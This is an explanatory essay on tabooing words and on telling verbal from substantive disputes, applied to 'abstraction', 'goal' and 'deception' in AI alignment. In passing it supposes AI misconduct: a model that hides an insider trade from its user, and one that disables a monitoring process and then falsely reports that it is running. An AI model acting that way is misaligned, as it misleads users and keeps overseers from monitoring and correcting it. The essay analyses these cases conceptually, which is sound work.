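# Tabooing contested words in AI alignment: "abstraction", "goal" and "deception"

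## What does it mean to taboo a word?

To taboo a word is to ban it and its close synonyms from a discussion, so that the speakers must describe what they mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, described the technique in two essays in February 2008. The essays are now on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), where users call the technique Rationalist Taboo. David Chalmers's "method of elimination" is a close counterpart in academic philosophy.

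Banning a word helps people find out what kind of disagreement they are having. A verbal dispute comes entirely from disagreement about what a word means, so it ends once both sides stop using the word. Any disagreement that remains after the ban is the residual dispute, and the two sides can now say what it is about. Before the ban, the two cases can sound identical, because in both one person asserts a sentence and the other denies it.

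### The rules

The name comes from a Hasbro party game in which a player must get a partner to say the word on a card without using that word or five others printed below it. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the example of "baseball", with "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base" forbidden. He describes it as a staged conflict between groups, in which people strike a thrown spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and run between four safe positions. He admits that mentioning the Yankees would work better in the game, where the partner only has to recall the word. That hint wouldn't help in an argument, because everybody already knows the word.

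Yudkowsky's version therefore has stricter rules than Hasbro's:

- The ban covers the word and all its short synonyms, whether or not a card lists them. For "free will" he would also bar "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible".
- Nobody may coin a new word or phrase to do the old one's job.
- In place of the word, speakers describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms".

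A tabooed word's replacement is the description that goes in its place. Yudkowsky thinks most philosophers would tell two people who disagree about free will to define the term carefully. He would tell them to describe, without using the term, what people have or lack. He is confident that this works far better than defining the term, although he argues from examples and offers no comparison of the two methods.

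The companion essay, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, explains why the rule is so strict. A familiar word summarizes the details, and a speaker who has the summary tends to stop looking at them. Yudkowsky's example is a student who goes to "school" to get an "education" and a "degree". Without those words, the student has to say that he sits beside bored teenagers, hears material he already knows, and forgets it after the test, all in return for a piece of paper. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but the second makes him much more likely to notice that he isn't learning anything. Replacing "school" with a synonym such as "college", or with a newly invented word, would not help him notice this.

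Yudkowsky had been more lenient about new words a few days earlier. In *Disputing Definitions*, an essay in the same series, he let two people arguing over "sound" use "alberzle" for one meaning and "bargulum" for the other. This works because each person can already say what he means and needs the new words only to keep the meanings apart. A new word would do little for someone who cannot say what "free will" means, because it would be as unexplained as the old one.

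### Sound, hemlock and artificial intelligence

Yudkowsky's main example is a dispute over the word "sound". A tree falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't, so they seem to contradict each other. In the longer version in *Disputing Definitions*, Albert argues from conservation of energy that the energy of the fall has to go somewhere, and Barry replies that a sound nobody hears is no sound. Each then finds a dictionary entry that supports him. The entries don't settle the dispute, because dictionary editors record how people use a word and have no special knowledge of what happens when a tree falls.

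If we ban "sound", each man has to give his membership test, the condition an event must meet before he applies the word. Albert's test is that the event generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry's is that it generates auditory experiences. Albert can grant that the tree caused no auditory experience, and Barry can grant that it set the air vibrating. They agreed all along about what happened in the forest, so their dispute was verbal. If someone questions "acoustic vibrations", Albert can replace it with "pressure waves in a material medium" and then, if necessary, with the wave equation.

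The hemlock example runs the other way. It grows out of an old syllogism: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal. If "human" means "mortal featherless biped", then the second premise already contains the conclusion, and the argument teaches nobody anything about Socrates. But suppose that Albert's test for "human" includes dying after a drink of hemlock, while Barry's includes surviving it. Both say "Socrates is human", and to a listener they agree. Replace the word with the two tests, and Albert expects a corpse where Barry expects a living man. Here the ban uncovers a residual dispute that the shared word had hidden, and a cup of hemlock would settle it. (A pedant could go on to taboo "hemlock", which in English names both a poisonous herb and a harmless conifer.)

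Yudkowsky thought that "Artificial Intelligence" hid a disagreement of this second sort. He imagined a group of futurists and guessed that at least half would say yes when asked whether AI would arrive within thirty years, and that they would congratulate each other on the consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using "Artificial Intelligence", "computers" or "think", they might describe quite different things. He ran no survey to test this, but he pointed to a list of 71 definitions of "intelligence" compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which at least shows that the word can be defined in many ways.

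*Disputing Definitions* ends with the remark that describing events in lower-level terms removes a substantial fraction of disputes over categories, but not all of them.

### Three kinds of replacement

The replacements in these examples differ in what a listener would have to check to find out whether the description holds, though Yudkowsky does not sort them into kinds.

A tabooed word can be replaced with **other words** that define it, such as "mortal featherless biped" for "human". A listener can check the definition against how people use the word and against the argument in which it appeared, which is enough to expose a circular syllogism. But this kind of replacement is the easiest to produce without thinking, since the new words may be as vague as the old one. The ban on synonyms exists mostly to prevent such vague replacements.

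A speaker can replace the word with a **description of a mechanism**. The tree's roots snap, the trunk hits the ground, and vibrations travel through the soil and air. To check this description, a listener has to find out how the process works. The description can be true even if nobody is there to observe it.

**A predicted observation.** Socrates drinks the hemlock and dies, or he drinks it and lives. A listener checks this by waiting and looking.

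Yudkowsky's rule allows both mechanisms and observations. Asking only "what do you expect to see?" is a narrower rule from another of his essays, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, which tells readers to ask what to anticipate before they ask what to believe. Both rules lead to the same conclusion about the falling tree. Albert and Barry expect the same playback from a sound recorder left in the forest, and the same trace from an electroencephalograph (a device that records electrical activity in the brain) attached to any brain in the world. Since they anticipate the same observations, they are probably arguing about labels.

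Even that essay doesn't treat anticipations as the only legitimate beliefs. A bowling ball dropped from a building 120 metres high takes √(2*h*/*g*), or about five seconds, to hit the ground, where *h* is the height and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A person can hear the crash, but the value of *g* is a belief about an unseen cause, and nobody could predict the time of the crash without it or something equivalent. A supposed mechanism can also fail to predict anything. Yudkowsky's example is phlogiston, the substance that alchemists held responsible for fire. It looked like a mechanism, but believers fitted it to each fire afterwards and it never ruled anything out in advance. So a described mechanism ought to have some observable consequences, but it doesn't follow that the description is only a list of them.

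### Three disputed words in alignment

In the debate over natural abstractions, an abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what is relevant for predicting things far away from it. A summary of a gas, for example, might keep its energy, volume and particle number but not the position of every particle. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different cognitive systems will converge on similar high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. If it is true, an AI system might come to share concepts such as "tree" with humans without anyone having to specify them. A commenter on Wentworth's piece objected that languages, cultures and academic fields already produce different abstractions in people with nearly identical brains.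 The commenter also distinguished the modest claim that useful summaries exist from the much stronger claim that there is one natural set of them.

A goal is, roughly, an outcome toward which a system directs its behaviour. Alignment researchers want to detect goals that nobody meant an AI system to have, but they disagree about where to look. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a behavioural camp, which holds that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts what the system does, and a mechanistic camp, which looks for goals in the system's internal states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds much more uncertainty about which drives, if any, to attribute to language models than to animals, for which feeding and fleeing are safe first guesses.

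Definitions of "deception" differ on whether it requires intent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports a standard philosophical definition, which is intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) deliberately leaves intention out and counts any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. Two researchers using these different definitions could agree on everything a chatbot did and still disagree about whether it deceived anyone.

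"Deception" is also a word on which the narrower rule and Yudkowsky's wider one can differ. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that produces one statement by tossing two coins. The first coin decides whether the system will trade on insider information, and the second, independently, decides whether it will admit this to the user. If the coins are fair, the system trades and conceals the trade in one run out of four. The output of that run looks just like the output of a system that conceals the trade because it benefits from misleading the user.

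Suppose two people disagree about whether the coin system "deceived" the user. If they may only say what they expect to find in that one transcript, they will find no difference. If they may describe mechanisms, they can say that the user's beliefs affect the report in the other system but not in the coin system. Observing more runs would help if the coins are fair, because the report would match the action in half of them, which would look odd for a calculating liar. Shkolnikov notes, however, that someone could bias the coins until nearly every run came out as a concealed trade, without making the mechanism any more deceptive. One would then have to change something else, such as whether the lie brings any advantage, and see whether the reports change with it. So people limited to predicting observations can often find the same difference as people who may describe mechanisms, provided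 that somebody has described the mechanisms first and so knows which experiment to run.

### Operationalization

Researchers who want to run such an experiment need an operationalization, a replacement that specifies which procedure or observation decides whether the term applies. The university notes *Operationism* give the textbook example of electric charge, in which an object is charged if the leaves of an electroscope diverge when someone brings the object near. An operationalization is thus a predicted observation that both sides agree will settle whether the word applies.

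The idea has a more radical ancestor in the physicist P. W. Bridgman's 1927 claim that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On that view, charge is nothing more than the electroscope test and other such procedures. People can taboo a word without accepting this. Two people can let the electroscope settle whether a rod is charged while both believe that charge is something more than moving leaves, and a common objection to operationalization is that a test can miss what people meant by the word.

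Social scientists have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, recommends their procedure, which is to turn the loose background concept into a systematized one before operationalizing it in measurement instruments. When people taboo a word, the equivalent is to agree on a description before choosing a test for it.

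Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s went ahead without either step, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs in her first few years of training and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many observers took this for language, on the standard that they would know it when they saw it. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee could learn language, recorded his chimpanzee Nim's sessions with trainers and counted the signs. He asked whether a more mundane mechanism could explain them. Perhaps the animals had learned that a rapid string of signs for food or tickles brought the treat sooner. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a repeated plea for an orange, without syntax, and the videotapes showed trainers cueing him without knowing it. Terrace didn't say he was tabooing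 "language", but he did much of what tabooing involves, because he replaced the word with a proposed mechanism and checked it against a count. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in current research on AI "scheming". Researchers define that term as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", so anyone who tries to replace it must also replace "goal", and soon afterwards "deception".

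## How can one tell whether a dispute is only about words?

In Yudkowsky's essays, people ban a word and then discover whether they agree. He doesn't explain what to conclude when the speakers run out of things to say after the ban and nobody is sure why. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a fuller account in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He defines a verbal dispute, offers a procedure for detecting one, and argues that the procedure fails for a few very basic concepts.

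### What makes a dispute verbal

His first example comes from the psychologist and philosopher William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree. The squirrel moves too, so the trunk is always between them. James wrote in 1907 that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what one means by "going round". In one sense he does, because he is first to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west of it. In another sense he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time, so he is never beside it or behind it. James thought that anyone who made this distinction would have no reason to go on arguing.

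Chalmers thinks it is too narrow to count a dispute as verbal only when the two sides mean different things by the same sentence and each is right about what it means. People often intend a word to mean whatever other speakers of their language mean by it. Daniel Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, whose first language is German, replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks the English word "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, which is a million million. Guido intends to use the word as English speakers do, so he has contradicted Fozzy and is wrong, even though the two agree about how many people there are.

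Chalmers wants his definition to cover both the Guido and squirrel cases. He calls a dispute over a sentence *S* "broadly verbal" if the two sides disagree about what some expression *T* in *S* means, and that disagreement entirely explains the dispute.

Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive (about more than words) therefore depends on what else the two people agree on. Two people who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved are having a verbal dispute if they argue over "The man goes round the squirrel". Two others might agree that he goes round some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse, and their dispute over the same sentence is substantive. So even if somebody shows that two researchers were arguing only about words when they disagreed over whether a chatbot "deceived" its user, the next two researchers to argue over it may have a substantive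 disagreement.

Critics have objected to the part of the definition about disagreeing over meaning, because it seems to require that speakers have beliefs about what their words mean. Cohnitz points to evidence that children learn to use words before they can make judgements about them. He adds that Guido and Fozzy, if asked, would both say that "seven billion people" means seven billion people. Inga Vermeulen makes a similar objection in *Words Matter* (2013). She and a whale specialist may have different beliefs about the word "whale", but if she uses it for whatever the specialist identifies as whales, they hardly disagree about its meaning.

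The objection seems to count against Chalmers's wording more than his idea. In a footnote he offers a substitute test, on which a dispute is verbal if two reasonable sides would agree about *S* once they agreed about the meaning of *T*. This test doesn't require every speaker to have beliefs about meaning, and Cohnitz thinks it is closer to the truth than the official definition. It can still fail in odd cases, such as when settling the meaning of a word puts two people in such a cooperative mood that they agree about everything else too. In his slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers also loosens the definition itself to require only that the two sides use *T* differently.

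### The method of elimination

People often cannot say exactly what they mean by a word, so comparing definitions is an unreliable way to find verbal disputes. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, insists against the biologist Linnaeus that the whale is a fish. The two men could agree about the whale's lungs and warm blood, and neither needs to have a definition of "fish" that anyone could compare with the other's. Chalmers's method of elimination avoids the need for definitions. It has three steps:

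1. Ban the suspect term *T*.
2. Look for a sentence *S′*, stated without *T*, that the two sides still dispute. Their dispute over *S′* must be more than verbal, and it must be part of their dispute over *S*.
3. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is no such sentence, the original dispute was wholly verbal, except in the special case where the language has run out of words for stating it.

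Suppose two people disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Without the word "killed", they can still argue about whether Oswald fired the fatal shot, so their dispute is about more than a word. But if two people disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find it hard to name anything about Pluto they disagree on without using the word "planet".

If the parties find an *S′* but suspect that their dispute over it is also verbal, they can ban a word in *S′* and start again. To save time, Chalmers suggests banning obvious synonyms along with *T*, much as Yudkowsky does. He doesn't claim the method can be applied mechanically. In step 2, the user has to recognize a dispute that is more than verbal, so the method relies on clear cases to help with unclear ones.

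*S′* only has to capture some of what the two sides were disagreeing about. It doesn't have to be a paraphrase of *S* or a prediction. For example, a compatibilist thinks that people could have free will even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything they do, and an incompatibilist denies this. After banning "free will", they might still disagree over "Moral responsibility is incompatible with determinism". That sentence doesn't describe a mechanism, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle it. Chalmers nevertheless treats the remaining disagreement as a sign that their dispute is substantive, although he would try banning "moral responsibility" as well to be sure.

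Yudkowsky bans "responsible" along with "free will", so the same two people could pass Chalmers's test for a substantive dispute and have nothing left to say under Yudkowsky's rules. Chalmers says explicitly that he isn't a verificationist, someone who holds that a dispute is substantive only if the parties disagree about what people can observe.

"Part of" is the hardest phrase in the three steps to pin down. On Chalmers's rough gloss, the dispute over *S′* is part of the dispute over *S* if the two sides, if reasonable, would agree that *S* is true once they agreed that *S′* is true, and would agree that *S* is false once they agreed that *S′* is false. Vermeulen objects that the first condition is too strong, and the Kennedy example supports her. Two people could agree that Oswald fired a shot that hit Kennedy and still dispute whether somebody else's shot killed him. But in the slides,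 settling *S′* need only "at least partly" settle *S*, which is enough to answer this objection.

In Vermeulen's other main example, Muriel, a German speaker, says in English that John has bought a "beamer". She means a video projector, the word's meaning in German, but her American friend Hanna thinks she means a BMW. Vermeulen worries that "A 'beamer' is a kind of car" would count as an *S′*, since the two women dispute it, and that a purely verbal dispute would then look partly substantive. Chalmers seems to have ruled this out, because he asks people to state their disagreement without using *or mentioning* the banned word, and he excludes any *S′* that bears on *S* only through a question about language.

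But if Hanna also doubts that John has bought a projector, she and Muriel have a real disagreement, and it still doesn't fit the gloss. If they came to agree that he had bought one, they shouldn't agree that he had bought a "beamer", because in English that would be false. Vermeulen isn't sure how to repair this. In practice it matters little, because banning the word has worked once Muriel and Hanna are talking about the projector.

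### Partly verbal disputes and the subscript gambit

With Hanna's doubt added, the dispute is partly verbal, because it comes partly from a difference over meaning and partly from a disagreement about what John bought. Chalmers thinks philosophy is full of such mixtures. Agreements can also be merely verbal, as when Albert and Barry both called Socrates "human" but expected hemlock to affect him differently.

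The free will debate shows that how much of a dispute is about words can vary from one pair of people to the next. One compatibilist and one incompatibilist may disagree about whether determinism leaves room for moral responsibility. Another pair may agree that it leaves room for a certain degree of moral responsibility but rules out any higher degree, such as the kind that would justify punishing people purely because they deserve it. They differ only over whether the lower degree is enough to be called "free will". Chalmers suggests that the first description might fit the philosopher P. F. Strawson and his son Galen, and the second J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom. Readers who saw only the sentences that each pair asserted and denied could easily mistake the two disputes for the same one.

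For disputes over a question of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends a special version of the method, which he calls the **subscript gambit**. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They both give up the word "freedom", call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and check whether they disagree about anything that involves either one. They might disagree over "Freedom₂ is required for moral responsibility" or "Freedom₁ is what we truly value", and then they know what to discuss. If they instead agree that freedom₁ brings a diluted kind of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be worth more if anybody had it, their dispute was probably verbal.

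Subscripts break Yudkowsky's ban on new words, but only in the way that his own "alberzle" and "bargulum" did.

Even after this, people sometimes insist that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers asks what could depend on the answer. They can use linguistics to find out how their community uses "freedom", and psychology to find out which concept most people have in mind. Once they know this and agree about everything else concerning freedom₁ and freedom₂, he thinks nothing important remains to be settled.

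He compares two questions that would normally be pointless: whether the man goes round the squirrel, and exactly where some particle is. Either could come to matter, the first if somebody offered a prize that paid out only if the man goes round the squirrel, and the second if the path of an asteroid heading for earth depended on the particle's position. The judges of the prize could answer the first question by checking how people use "go round", but studying how people use words wouldn't show where the particle is.

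Chalmers therefore advises asking what we want X for instead of what X is. A psychologist might want "belief" to mean whatever explains a person's behaviour, or whatever that person would sincerely assert. If these are different mental states, it doesn't matter much which of them we call "belief".

### When the words run out

Chalmers calls the exception in step 3 vocabulary exhaustion. Speakers of a language whose only predicate is "tall" could have a real disagreement about who is tall, but if they banned the word, they couldn't state it. He argues that a milder form of the problem remains in English, even though it has many more words.

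Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right. The Kantian thinks this depends on whether the act respects certain duties, and the consequentialist thinks it depends on the results. They ban "right" and find that they still disagree about what people ought to do. But "ought" is nearly a synonym, so they ban that too, along with every other moral term they can think of. They may then agree on every non-moral fact about the act, and neither can state a disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have reached a bedrock concept, one so basic that nobody can restate disputes about it in simpler terms, so he doesn't conclude that they were arguing only about words.

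Chalmers's other main examples are consciousness and existence. Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. They could switch to "has experiences", or to "there is something it is like to be a mouse", but these are variants of the same idea. Yudkowsky's rule gives a different result. Anyone applying it strictly would probably conclude that the two were arguing about a label, because they describe the behaviour and the brain in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues differently but reaches a similar conclusion, that questions about consciousness are empty once we have settled what a system can discriminate, report and so on. Chalmers disagrees with Dennett, and he admits that philosophers' views about which concepts are bedrock tend to follow from their other commitments.

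He says that people can only rarely escape a ban on a favourite word by claiming that it is bedrock. If two people agree about everything else to do with an object but disagree about whether it is a car, hardly anyone would think they had a further fact about cars to discover. If a concept keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself, that is some evidence that it is bedrock. But nobody has a reliable test, and he calls such diagnoses "almost always tentative and controversial".

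Cohnitz thinks that bedrock lets philosophical disputes "off the hook too easily". Philosophers usually argue about fundamental questions in fundamental terms, so almost none of their disputes about logic, truth and existence could be called verbal. He uses an example that Chalmers had used elsewhere, in which two apples lie on a table. Humans say there are two objects, while Martians say there are three because they also count the pair as an object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects" and stop arguing.

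But suppose each species has its own primitive concept of existence. The humans will insist that m-objects don't exist, and the Martians will insist that more exists than the two h-objects. Neither side can put this in simpler terms, so by Chalmers's method their dispute would count as substantive. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other. He calls this a *deep* conceptual disagreement, whereas rational speakers can end a *shallow* one by distinguishing two meanings.

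Chalmers can partly answer this, because he counts a dispute as bedrock only if both sides use the same bedrock concept. The Martians and humans in Cohnitz's story don't, so their dispute isn't bedrock. But it is hard to find out whether two sides share a concept. If two people have nothing left to say after a word is banned, the method doesn't show whether they were arguing about words, have reached bedrock, or have different primitive concepts that neither can explain to the other.

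Looking at how they use the word won't necessarily help either. Chalmers himself says that one community could call flies conscious and another only humans, and both could still have the same concept. He accepts that we have to decide "independently" whether the two sides have run out of other words for a real disagreement or the dispute was verbal all along. Cohnitz offers no test in its place, and says that philosophers who think disputes about existence are merely conceptual will need separate evidence for that.

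So the method is more reliable when it finds a residual dispute than when it finds none. How much this matters for alignment depends on the word. Chalmers's candidates for bedrock include consciousness, certain moral and epistemic "oughts", some logical concepts such as negation, and possibly explanation, but not "abstraction", "goal" or "deception". However, he expects other philosophers to add intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions, and some definitions of "deception" require an intention. A researcher might therefore claim to have reached bedrock at "the model intended to mislead". Others could fairly ask for an argument, since most words that someone finds hard to replace are not bedrock.

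### When the word is worth arguing about

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter because people have attached consequences to a word. Whether a killing counts as "murder" can be a question about language, but the answer makes a great difference to the defendant. The same goes for contracts. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. He and the other man may differ only over what counts as an "argument", but they have to settle that to determine whether he got what he paid for. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also carry condemnation. Even if a philosopher can easily distinguish two senses of "torture", the public's attitude to an interrogation may depend on whether it is called torture.

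Vermeulen thinks this happens in philosophy more often than Chalmers allows. She imagines two philosophers, A and B, who disagree about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. A uses "terrorism" for violence against non-combatants for political purposes. B uses it for political violence meant to spread fear in a wider community, whoever the victims are. Each accepts what the other says, given the other's meaning, so there is no residual dispute. They can drop the word and stop arguing, but other people will go on debating terrorism, and it will be no clearer what those people are debating.

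She calls this a *vital* verbal dispute, and she would settle it by explication, a procedure she adapts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. People first say what they want the word for, without using the word itself. For instance, they might want to know whether some kinds of political violence are morally worse than others. Then they revise the word's meaning to suit that purpose. They split it into two words if lawyers and moral philosophers need different distinctions.

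This is a fair criticism of elimination as a complete treatment, though Chalmers had already conceded much of it. He describes the quarrel over Pluto as a debate in the "ethics of terminology", the philosopher C. S. Peirce's phrase, and says that questions about what a word ought to mean are "certainly substantive". He also ends his paper by praising Carnap. The two of them differ mainly in emphasis. Elimination suits two people who want to find out whether they disagree about the world, but a research field that will keep using the word needs to do more.

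People sometimes argue about what a word ought to mean by using the word, which philosophers call "metalinguistic negotiation". *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) begins with a story from the philosopher R. M. Hare about a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to quite different people and actions. They seem to have a genuine disagreement, and many philosophers have inferred from such cases that both sides must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference because the two sides might mean different things and still disagree about how people should use the word.

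*Metalinguistic Negotiation* describes exchanges in which speakers negotiate over how to use their words and which concepts to employ, without asserting conflicting contents. People can do this openly, by saying "we should use the word in this way", but *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation*, by Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell, reserves the term **metalinguistic negotiation** for cases where they do it implicitly. For example, someone who says "That *is* terrorism" may be recommending a use of the word, although the sentence looks like a plain report about an attack.

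Banning a word can easily make people miss such a negotiation. If A and B may neither use nor mention "terrorism", they will find that they agree about every attack, and may conclude that they never disagreed. But perhaps A wanted to use the word to condemn attacks on civilians in particular, which he can't say without mentioning it. So before concluding that a dispute is only about words, it is worth briefly lifting the ban and asking what each side would lose if the other's usage were adopted.

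It is less clear how often people negotiate in this way. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* raises the objection that most speakers don't think they are arguing about words, so the theory implies that competent people are largely unaware of what they are saying. Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. These objections count against treating most moral or aesthetic arguments as negotiations over words, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that people sometimes argue about how to use a word and have good reason to.

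### "Deceptive techniques" in California law

Words in statutes are the clearest examples of words that people cannot simply agree to stop using. California's SB 53, which the AGORA database of AI laws records as enacted on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these incidents include a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", unless the developer was running an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Another law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), adds that the model's conduct must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

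Suppose a developer's logs show that a model switched off a monitoring process and then reported that the process was still running. The engineers may agree about which commands the model gave, what it reported and how much danger resulted, but they may still disagree about whether its behavior was "deceptive", because some of them think deception requires intent and others don't. In a research paper, they could call the two senses deception₁ and deception₂ and describe the logs using both terms.

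People with a legal duty to report incidents have to decide whether to file a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also creates civil penalties, so a court might have to decide whether a company that didn't file a report broke the law. The judge would probably have to use other words to explain what "deceptive" covers, but would still have to rule on whether the facts fall under the word that the legislature chose.

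Lawyers can already slip from one reading to another without noticing. The Future of Privacy Forum paraphrases this kind of incident as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards". But "deliberately" does not appear in the clause as Mayer Brown gives it, and "to subvert" could refer to either what the model was trying to do or what its conduct achieved. A developer who accepts the paraphrase would want evidence about the model's aims before filing a report, while the logs might be enough for a developer who thinks the clause refers to what the conduct achieved.

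## What do the two sides expect to see when they argue about natural abstractions?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, so two people can both reject it for reasons that have nothing in common. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* he divides it into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself can hold the information that is relevant far away from it.
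- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Only abstractability is about the world alone. In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that something like it must be true pretty often for science to work as it does. An engineer who needed the position of every molecule in a boiler could never predict its behavior.

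The other two sub-claims are about minds, and either could fail by itself. People might use summaries that leave out what matters, or AI systems might all learn the same summaries, but not the ones we use. None of the three sub-claims is about what a system wants, so an AI could apply the concept "tree" to the same things we do and still be indifferent to trees.

The wording also varies. In the 2021 wording, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts that people typically use, while in the slides the claim is only that most human concepts work this way. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (McDougall, 2021) defines the hypothesis as the claim that there exist abstractions on which we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge. A few such abstractions would make that true, even if none of them were human concepts.

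### A colour camera and a pixel game

At the start of the LessWrong essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic quotes McDougall's definition and says he thinks it is false. He argues that when systems do share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike rather than because of the world. He then asks when two systems that *don't* share abstractions would count as a refutation.

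Suppose two systems have the same goals and the same freedom to explore one world, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. An examiner questions both and finds that only the first has a concept of "blue". The critic doubts that anybody would count this against the hypothesis, since the difference obviously comes from the cameras. He suspects that one could remove any concept by taking away the right senses.

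Differences in environment don't count either. Someone from North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with outsiders, probably has no concept of a laptop computer. The critic would be impressed only if the islander moved to a city, used a laptop for ten hours a day as a programmer, and still lacked the concept.

His next example is a game in which the player moves a cursor over a 6 by 6 board of black or white pixels and can flip the colour of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, the player gets one point for every black pixel in the top half and one for every white pixel in the bottom half, so a perfect score is 36.

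A program can play perfectly by listing what to do at each of the 36 positions for each of the two colours, a total of 72 cases. If the training process penalizes long programs, it might instead produce one that sorts the positions into "top half" and "bottom half" and needs only four cases. Unlike the long program, the short one uses an abstraction, because it keeps the part of a pixel's position that affects the score and drops the exact coordinates. The critic expects defenders of the hypothesis to explain away this difference by pointing to the different selection pressures. He thinks they would similarly point to physical constraints if a tarantula sat through lectures on Bulgarian history and learned nothing about Bulgaria.

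Finally, the critic changes only the utility function, the rule by which a system scores outcomes. System A uses the scoring rule above. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Both see the whole board and have to keep their programs short. The critic expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle". He didn't train the two systems to test this, but the prediction is plausible for a game this small.

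If defenders treat all these cases as exceptions, their hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, environments, constraints, selection pressures and utility functions. The critic doesn't think "a wide variety" is a good description of those systems. He compares the narrowed hypothesis to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which systems converge if they are exactly the same in every respect.

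He also considers some ways to rescue the hypothesis:

- Its defenders could name the abstractions that survive every change of senses, pressures and goals.
- They could say how similar two systems have to be. Alex Altair, with whom the critic had discussed the question, suggested that a small change in a utility function might alter a system's abstractions only slightly, while a large change in the abstractions would take an exponentially different utility function.
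- They could claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions and drop the claim that most minds will find it. General relativity may be the correct way to think about gravity even if many intelligent agents never learn it. To get convergence back, someone would have to prove that agents can't achieve their goals without the objective set.

### Which of the four conditions do defenders accept?

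The critic had to guess what defenders of the hypothesis would say, and in the first reply in the comments, a defender corrected part of his guess. The defender agreed that systems have to interact with mostly the same environment, but said they don't need similar senses, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts for us as our capabilities grew.

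The commenter also denied that systems need similar constraints, selection pressures or utility functions to converge. If systems that differed in these ways failed to converge, that would be one of the "most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

On this view, the pixel game still isn't a counterexample. The hypothesis applies only when the environment and the pressures reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the system has acquired them, which neither pixel player has. According to the commenter, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions, and a fully general agent needs to be able to use nearly all of them. A weaker agent uses some of them, and which ones can depend on its senses and goals. The commenter doesn't expect agents to use a continuum of abstractions. Finding systems that drew the boundary of "tree" in many slightly different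 places, with nothing favouring any of them, would presumably count against the hypothesis.

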